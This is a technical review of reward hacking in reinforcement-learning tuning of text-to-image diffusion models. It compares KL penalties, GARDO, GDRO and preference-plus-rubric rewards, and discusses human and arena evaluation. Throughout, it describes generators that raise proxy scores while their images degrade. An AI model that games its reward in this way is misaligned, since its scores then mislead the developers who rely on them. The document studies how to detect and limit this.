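Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two models' distributions of finished images, so *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh et al., 2025) approximates it from the network's denoising predictions. The method adjusts the noise behind a single image to raise a reward, without training the generator, and the approximation keeps the result close to what the model would normally draw. In the paper's tests, an earlier method without such a limit produced almost completely black pictures when given a reward for dark images.

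Flow-GRPO offers an easier route because it adds random noise at every drawing step. From the same half-finished image, the tuned and base networks predict different averages for the next one, $\mu_{\text{tuned}}$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$. The noise has the same variance $s^2$ for both, so the KL for that step is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{step}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{tuned}} - \mu_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}{2s^2}.$$

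Adding up the per-step distances and averaging over the tuned model's images gives a distance for the whole drawing process, which is never smaller than the distance between the finished images. Liu and colleagues already compute the per-step distance for their KL penalty. The per-step distance depends on the noise level, so a developer must keep the noise setting fixed across all saved copies of the model.

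A developer can also calculate the smallest distance that a gain requires. Raising a success rate from $q$ to $p$ takes at least

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

nats. With Flow-GRPO's published GenEval scores, this is 0.02 for single objects, 0.49 for counting and 1.36 for position, or about 0.4 on average over the six skills. The true minimum is somewhat higher because success rates vary between prompts. If a tuned model has moved ten nats, most of that movement was unnecessary for its score.

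KL divergence from the original model is hard to compare across methods. Choosing the best of $n$ samples gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 1.8 for 16 images. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ selection for a similar improvement.

### The same score with and without a penalty

Flow-GRPO's two GenEval models show that models with the same proxy score can produce very different images. Both reached 0.95 on GenEval, one with a KL penalty and one without. With the penalty, the DeQA quality score barely changed and ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03. Without it, DeQA dropped from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward halved.

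Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. Liu and colleagues got a different result for image generators. Their penalized model took longer to train, but it reached the same reward as the unpenalized one and kept its image quality. The results may differ because of what the gold measure covers. In the language experiments, the proxy and gold scores measured the same thing. GenEval's reward ignores image quality, so a penalty can discourage drift towards ugly pictures without lowering the reward. Neither paper tests this explanation, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on their training settings.

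A KL penalty on every image also slows learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by penalizing only suspicious images. It ranks the images in each batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, and applies the penalty to images that the training reward ranks much higher than the others do. This affects about 10% of images. The method also periodically resets the reference model so that the penalty doesn't pull a much-improved network back to its starting point. Finally, it gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

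Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained for 2,000 steps on GenEval's reward. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences, and diversity measures how much images generated from the same prompt differ.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.73 |
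| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 28.6 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 24.95 |

GARDO recovers most of the lost HPSv3 score but stays below the base model. He, Ye and colleagues list Aesthetic Score and ImageReward among the "unseen" metrics, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize, and it also uses diversity directly in training. HPSv3 is therefore better evidence, though it is still an automatic scorer.

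The CLIPScore column shows that a poorly chosen second measure can miss the damage. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) takes a rise in CLIPScore as a sign that its GenEval gain did not come from reward hacking (raising the score without improving the images). But CLIPScore also rose in the run without a penalty, while HPSv3 fell by almost a third.

### Curves over training steps

No published study seems to have fitted curves of proxy and gold scores against distance from the starting model for an image generator. Several have plotted scores against training steps, which is a rougher version of the same test. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on different rewards and tracked eight scores. Models trained on a detector or on ORM, the prompt-matching scorer, kept improving on their own reward but got worse on human preference, aesthetics and DeQA. The model trained on HPS,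 a preference score, improved on preference and aesthetics but got worse on composition. Its plot ends at 1,200 steps because its scores collapsed soon afterwards. Combining HPS with the detector gave smaller, steadier gains. VQAScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

In the final test, GPT-4o graded images for a separate set of prompts. The detector-trained model beat the untuned one on both aesthetics (0.44 against 0.38) and consistency with the prompt (0.29 against 0.24). Whether its images had become less attractive therefore depends on which automatic scorer is used.

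Two other papers describe a turning point. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 reward kept rising while the images became badly over-saturated from around step 160. The paper attributes this to GRPO dividing rewards by their spread within a group. If four images score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a meaningless difference of 0.01 drives the update. This matters less for GenEval's reward, where differences within a group are usually large. When He, Ye and colleagues removed the division, HPSv3 rose only from 6.73 to 6.91.

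*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that its proxy and a held-out PickScore rose together at first, then PickScore stalled or fell. The model had started adding people the prompts didn't ask for and drifting towards an anime style. PickScore is the gold measure here, but it is also a common training reward and has its own weaknesses.

In GARDO's text-rendering run, text accuracy rose from 0.92 at 600 steps to 0.96 at 1,400 steps, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60. This last part of the gain in text accuracy came with a small loss on every other measure in the comparison except CLIPScore, which stayed at 28.7.

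Correctness may peak much later than image quality, if it peaks at all. He, Ye and colleagues trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked them to draw ten.

| Training | One to nine objects | Ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Strong penalty ($\beta = 0.04$) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 |

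Accuracy on the counts used in training rose each time the penalty became weaker, and the models also improved on a count they had not been trained on. Learning to count may therefore require a larger distance than good-looking pictures allow.

### A single score for both

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, combine the two measures into one "corrected score". Their method, GDRO, tunes a generator on images drawn in advance, which saves computation. They compared it with Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev, and a small user study convinced them that high rewards could hide worse pictures. They then turned to UnifiedReward, a scorer that grades an image's alignment with the prompt, coherence and style. With $r$ as the GenEval score and $\hat u$ as the average of the coherence and style grades,

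$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat u - 3) + 0.2.$$

The formula subtracts 3 because the grades mostly fall between 3 and 4, and adds 0.2 only to make the charts easier to draw. By this score, Flow-GRPO peaked after about 100 GPU-hours, although its GenEval score kept rising.

The position of that peak depends heavily on the formula. The last two columns below show the score recalculated from the published grades, first with 2 in place of 3 and then with the alignment grade included in $\hat u$.

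| Model | GenEval | $\hat u$ | Corrected score | With 2 in place of 3 | With alignment included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX.1-dev | 0.618 | 3.43 | 0.465 | 1.08 | 0.438 |
| Flow-GRPO, 680 steps | 0.852 | 3.32 | 0.476 | 1.33 | 0.507 |
| Flow-GRPO, 920 steps | 0.893 | 3.30 | 0.464 | 1.36 | 0.509 |
| GDRO, 700 steps | 0.852 | 3.37 | 0.515 | 1.37 | 0.531 |

The published formula gives the 920-step model about the same score as the untuned one. A drop of 0.13 in $\hat u$, on a scale from 1 to 5, cancels a 28-point gain on GenEval because the formula subtracts 3 from $\hat u$, which turns a 4% fall into a 31% fall. If the formula subtracted 2 instead, the tuned model would score far higher than the untuned one, and its score would still be rising at 920 steps.

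Leaving out alignment is also questionable. Wang, Chen and colleagues drop it on GenEval because it rises along with reward hacking. GenEval's prompts mention only objects and their attributes, so lost background detail doesn't lower the grade. But the training was meant to improve prompt following, so a real improvement would also raise alignment. GDRO ranks first in every version, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the estimate of when Flow-GRPO started to go wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that UnifiedReward can't measure the degree of hacking precisely. Plotting the two scores separately would avoid having to choose a constant.

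### Why compositional prompts suit human labels

Gao and colleagues used a model instead of people to label preferences because human labels are expensive, and models often differ so little that a reliable curve takes a very large number of labels. Both problems are smaller for compositional prompts, because the gains are tens of points and whether an image shows four cows has a definite answer.

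Bhatnagar measured how consistent such labels are. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 images agreed on 98, and a third labeller agreed with one of them on 93 of another 100. Agreement was lower on the prompts that only one of the two models could solve, where two labellers agreed on 50 of 55. The five disputes were about how to read a colour or a count, and written rules settled them.

People can also judge whether a single image matches its prompt, so labels for early and late checkpoints are directly comparable. Separate labels for each object, colour and position would show which requirement starts to fail first. Preferences usually come from choosing between two images, so each checkpoint has to be compared with another source of images. Two people can disagree about an image's beauty without either being wrong, and the usual automatic beauty scorers often can't tell a clean image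 from a distorted one.

### The missing experiment

Bhatnagar's labels cover the base model and one released Flow-GRPO model, and two points are too few to show a peak. A reasonable design would train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's reward with and without the KL penalty, using three random seeds for each. Each run would provide five checkpoints, spaced by distance from the base model instead of by training step. Some should come from well after the score reaches 0.95, because a decline may appear only after the point where training stops in most papers.

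Each of the 30 copies and the base model would draw one image for each of 400 new prompts, for a total of 12,400 images. Labellers who don't know which model drew an image would record whether it meets each requirement in the prompt and whether it has a visible defect. These two results need separate curves because correctness could keep improving while quality falls. Running GenEval's detector and a VQA judge on the same images would show how often each passes incorrect images as the distance grows.

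At a success rate of 90%, 400 images give a standard error of 1.5 points. Averaged over three seeds, a five-point fall between two distances would be about four standard errors, not counting variation between training runs, which is the reason for using several seeds. *Reward Score Matching* reports that one of its baselines varied so much from seed to seed that early leads deserve caution. The analysis should fit more than one formula, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and the language-model curve has no such ceiling.

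The labelling would take about 207 hours at one minute per image and cost about £2,700 at the £13.20 an hour that Hu and colleagues paid. Training would cost much more. Six Flow-GRPO runs would need about 12,000 GPU-hours, at about 2,000 each. Choi and colleagues' faster method would cut the total to about 540 GPU-hours, plus the extra needed to push each run past 0.95.

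## What people prefer, on their own prompts

Checking whether one finished model beats its base model takes far fewer labels than plotting a whole curve. It can also settle whether users would want the tuned model's pictures, which automatic scorers can't do. The result depends partly on how the developer sets up the comparison.

### Running the comparison

Both models should generate images from the same prompts and random seeds. Labellers should see the images in random order without knowing which model made them. Bhatnagar also sent both images of a prompt to the same labeller, so that a strict or lenient labeller would affect both models equally. Three people should label each image and the majority should decide, so that one labeller's mistake doesn't change the result.

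Labellers should judge correctness one element at a time, and separately judge whether the picture looks good. For "a photo of a red umbrella and a green cow", they would answer four questions about correctness: is there an umbrella, is it red, is there a cow, and is it green? If they only chose the image they preferred, an attractive picture with a brown cow could beat an ugly one with a green cow, and the developer wouldn't know whether correctness or appearance had changed.

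The question format can change which model wins. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 100,000 ratings of four generators in four formats. Raters scored an image from 1 to 5, marked which words of the prompt it matched, answered yes-or-no questions about each element, or chose between two images. The paper measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

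| Format | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Marking words | 0.66–0.82 |
| Questions about each element | 0.57–0.75 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Choosing between two images | 0.45 and 0.49 (averages on two prompt sets) |

On 1,000 prompts from existing datasets, Google's Muse scored higher than its Imagen model when raters marked words, but raters preferred Imagen when they compared images side by side. The other two rating formats showed no significant difference. On 1,000 prompts written to test particular skills, Muse did better in all four formats.

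Human scores also vary between studies. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) closely followed the 2025 human audit of GenEval, with 249 new annotators and three ratings per image. Stable Diffusion XL scored 53.1%, compared with 56.6% in the earlier audit, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 78.7%, compared with 77.0%. The two studies agree well, but a gap of 2 to 4 points is as large as the difference between many tuned models, so the base and tuned models need to be rated in the same study.

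### How many images

Suppose the true success rates are $p_1$ for one model and $p_2$ for the other. The number of images needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing rates of 85% and 90% takes 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 images per model.

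| True success rates | Images per model |
|---|---|
| 70% and 95% | about 30 |
| 85% and 90% | about 680 |
| 95% and 97% | about 1,500 |

An afternoon of labelling would be enough to detect a gain as large as the one Flow-GRPO reports on GenEval, but telling two good tuned models apart takes a larger study. That study, with three labels on each of 1,360 images, would cost about £900 at one minute per label and the £13.20 an hour used in earlier estimates.

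The formula assumes that the two sets of images are unrelated and that each image has a different prompt. Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because hard prompts tend to be hard for both. If the two models' successes had a correlation of one third, about 460 prompts would be enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 90%.

A developer needs about 780 votes on different prompts to distinguish a model that wins 55% of votes from one that wins half. Published studies are often much smaller. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, sensibly evaluates text accuracy and visual quality separately, but it uses 30 prompts and one annotator, who was also an author of the paper. A model has to win about 68% of 30 comparisons to be two standard errors from a tie.

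### User studies of tuned models

The most informative user study of reward hacking comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues, who developed GDRO. They tuned FLUX.1-dev to write text in images, using a text-reading program as the scorer. For each of 20 prompts, 21 people saw four images and picked the best one on each of text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality, for a total of 420 votes per question. Voters could declare a tie between the three tuned models.

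| Model | Program's text score | Text accuracy | Match to prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier checkpoint | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later checkpoint | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between tuned models | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

People barely noticed the last 8 points of text score and mostly called text accuracy a tie. The images still got worse, because Flow-GRPO had learned to draw the words large and straight, which suits the scoring program but crowds out the rest of the scene. In one example, a map turned into a giant banner. The untuned model won only 8 of the 420 votes on text accuracy, so people probably did notice the first part of the gain.

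The table makes Flow-GRPO look somewhat worse than it is, because its votes were split between two checkpoints. Together they won 26.4% of the votes on matching the prompt, almost the same as the untuned model's 26.7%. The 420 votes also cover only 20 prompts. The 17-point gap between the untuned model and the later checkpoint is therefore somewhere between 1.3 standard errors, if all 21 people always agreed, and about six, if all the votes were independent.

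This reward was a text-reading program, so the study can't show what people think of a model tuned on GenEval. Wang, Chen and colleagues also tuned models on GenEval, but they graded those models' images only with an automatic scorer.

Other studies use different designs. For *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026), 18 people compared a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the original on 60 prompts, including anime, paintings and photos. They said only which image they preferred given the prompt, so their votes mix correctness with taste. Counting wins per prompt avoids treating 18 opinions of one pair as 18 separate results. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports separate ratings for image quality, aesthetics and match to the prompt. But its researchers kept refining the scoring guidelines during the evaluation, so early and late ratings may follow different rules.

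Dropping ties can also make a small preference look large. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes training data for a preference scorer. Annotators pick the best and worst of six images, once for following the prompt and once for looks, and the researchers drop groups that seem indistinguishable. That is reasonable for training data, but in a comparison of two models, dropping ties would turn 9 wins, 1 loss and 90 ties into a win rate of 90%.

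### Human labels on a GenEval-tuned model

Bhatnagar's study seems to be the only one in which people judged images from a model tuned on GenEval's reward. Its results on position prompts are strong evidence of a real gain, but its 6,371 labels are limited evidence about users. The study compared a tuned image with one selected from several base images. A typical user looks at the first image, so the tuned model's lead is presumably larger in ordinary use. The labels also record only whether each image is correct, not which image people prefer, and all the prompts follow GenEval's templates.

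### Arena voting

An image arena collects votes on prompts that users write themselves. A user types a prompt, sees images from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then turns all the votes into one score per model. The usual formula, known as Elo after the chess rating system, gives model A's expected share of votes against model B as

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their scores. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

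The best-known site is Arena, formerly LMArena. Artificial Analysis and Alibaba run others. *Z-Image* (2025), a report on an open image generator, uses these in place of automatic metrics. A developer without access to these sites can organize blind votes in-house. *Boogu-Image-0.1* describes an internal copy of Arena that ranked models in the same order as the public site, with a correlation of 0.986 between the scores.

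Arena votes are better evidence of what users like than of whether an image is correct. Liang and colleagues, who built WeGenBench, tried this kind of voting and found that a striking style easily sways people at first glance. A voter who likes the lighting may not check whether the image has the right number of objects. Votes also don't record why an image lost, so a developer can't tell from them whether to work on counting or on colours.

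### Tuning on five million votes

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company that runs Arena, used the site's votes as training data in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model on about five million votes to score images so that the difference between two scores predicts which image a user would choose. They then tuned FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight, 32-billion-parameter generator, on prompts from Arena users.

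Training on this preference score alone barely helped. The score kept rising while the images first stopped improving and then got worse, and the model left out more and more of what the prompts asked for. Ban and colleagues explain this by the use of a single number, since a more attractive picture can make up for a missing object. They therefore added three kinds of checks:

- Faithfulness questions test whether the requested content is there. A language model wrote about 18 per prompt.
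- Constraint questions test whether the picture contains things the user didn't want. They apply only to prompts that leave little freedom, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". For "cat in red moccasins", extra scenery is fine.
- Hack detectors look for garbled writing and for photographic realism where the user asked for another style. The team chose these two after examining 205 failures of an earlier version. A detector can cancel a positive preference reward but never adds reward, so the generator can't earn anything by pleasing it.

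Ban and colleagues measured progress by having Gemini 3.5 Flash choose between the tuned and untuned models' images on 1,000 Arena prompts, then repeated the test with GPT-5.4. A 50% win rate for the tuned model means no improvement.

| Training reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT's published mix, including a GenEval stage | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
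| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same with hack detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two networks' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Training on preference or faithfulness alone was not enough. Faithfulness alone washed out detail, and rewarding it could also lead a generator to overdo the prompt. When a user wanted toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a model trained on both preference and faithfulness added a solid wooden horse.

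The details of the combination also affected the win rate, as judged by Gemini. Applying the constraint questions to every prompt lowered it from 64.2% to 60.5%. Giving reward for passing the hack detectors, instead of only using them to cancel reward, lowered it from 63.5% to 52.6%. Training the preference model on more votes raised the win rate with diminishing returns, from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

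These figures are somewhat optimistic. Ban and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of five checkpoints, chosen using the same 1,000 prompts. Gemini models also wrote the checklists, which may be why Gemini's judgements favoured the final model more than GPT-5.4's did. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the final model won 60.1% of the comparisons judged by Gemini.

The live votes are stronger evidence. Tuning raised FLUX.2-dev's Arena score from 1,133 to 1,202 and Ideogram 4's from 1,204 to 1,224. By the Elo formula, users would choose the tuned FLUX.2-dev over the original about 60% of the time, which is between the two automatic judges' estimates. The stated uncertainties of ±14 and ±13 combine to about ±19, so FLUX.2-dev's 69-point gain is clear. Ideogram 4's gain of about 20 points has an uncertainty of ±14, so it could be small.

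The training prompts, the votes and the final test all came from Arena's users, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere. Ban and colleagues also entered only models trained on the combined reward. Users therefore confirmed that the full method works, but the evidence for what each part adds still comes from automatic judges.

### Do compositional scores predict votes?

If compositional skill matters to users, models that do well on compositional benchmarks should win more user votes. Hu and colleagues compared their GenOlympiad scores with results from three arenas and describe the correlation as strong. But they note that Nano Banana Pro, which scored by far the highest among the image generators they tested, has only a middling rank in the three arenas.

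Four models appear both in their results and in the Arena scores that Ban and colleagues list.

| Model | GenOlympiad strict score | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 1,232 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 1,258 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 1,261 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.5 | 1,133 |

The benchmark ranks FLUX.2-dev below the three stronger models, but it puts those three in the reverse of their Arena order, although the two highest Arena scores are too close to separate. A correlation across many models can therefore be high because strong and weak generators differ in most respects, even if the benchmark is a poor guide to which of two strong generators users prefer.

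Comparing images in pairs may predict people's votes better than scoring them one at a time. *GenArena* (2026) reports a rank correlation with Arena of 0.36 when GPT-4.1 scored each image by itself, and 0.86 when Qwen3-VL-8B chose between pairs. These results are for image editing, and the two methods used different judges.

Even a perfect correlation across models between compositional scores and people's votes wouldn't show that tuning for composition makes people prefer a model's images, because newer generators tend to be better at counting and also at light, faces and texture. Reward tuning changes a single network and can improve its counting while making its textures worse, as Flow-GRPO did without a KL penalty.

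### Templates and real requests

This evidence may mean that a GenEval gain hardly matters in ordinary use, because few people type "a photo of a bench left of a bear". That prompt has nine words, while the median prompt has 27 in the general English half of WeGenBench, which Liang and colleagues modelled on real usage. Only 11.7% of the prompts in that half have ten or fewer words. GenEval's prompts also leave out setting, mood and style, so a model can score well on them while losing everything else a user might want.

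The opposite reading is that long prompts contain many small compositional requests. About 63% of WeGenBench's nearly 18,000 checklist questions are about objects, their attributes or the relations between them, though Liang and colleagues included many hard prompts, which probably raises that share. The Arena prompts average 18 faithfulness questions. If a generator gets each element right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it satisfies all 18 in about 40% of images. At 97%, it does so in 58%. People who write long prompts could therefore easily notice a small gain in reliability on single elements.

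The data favour the second reading for instruction-following in general. Adding faithfulness questions to the preference reward raised the win rate from 51% to 59% with Gemini as the judge and from 42% to 56% with GPT-5.4. But the questions helped only when combined with a reward for how the picture looks.

For GenEval scores, the data fit the first reading better. The DiffusionNFT mix, the only tested recipe with a GenEval stage, lost to the untuned FLUX.2-dev on users' prompts. The GenEval reward was active in only 30 of its 150 training steps, so the other rewards may be why it lost. However, automatic preference scores on DrawBench rose when Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with a KL penalty.

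No published study seems to have asked people to choose between that tuned model and its base model on users' own prompts. Both models are free to download, and about 780 blind votes, each on a different prompt, would show whether users prefer the tuned one at least 55% of the time.
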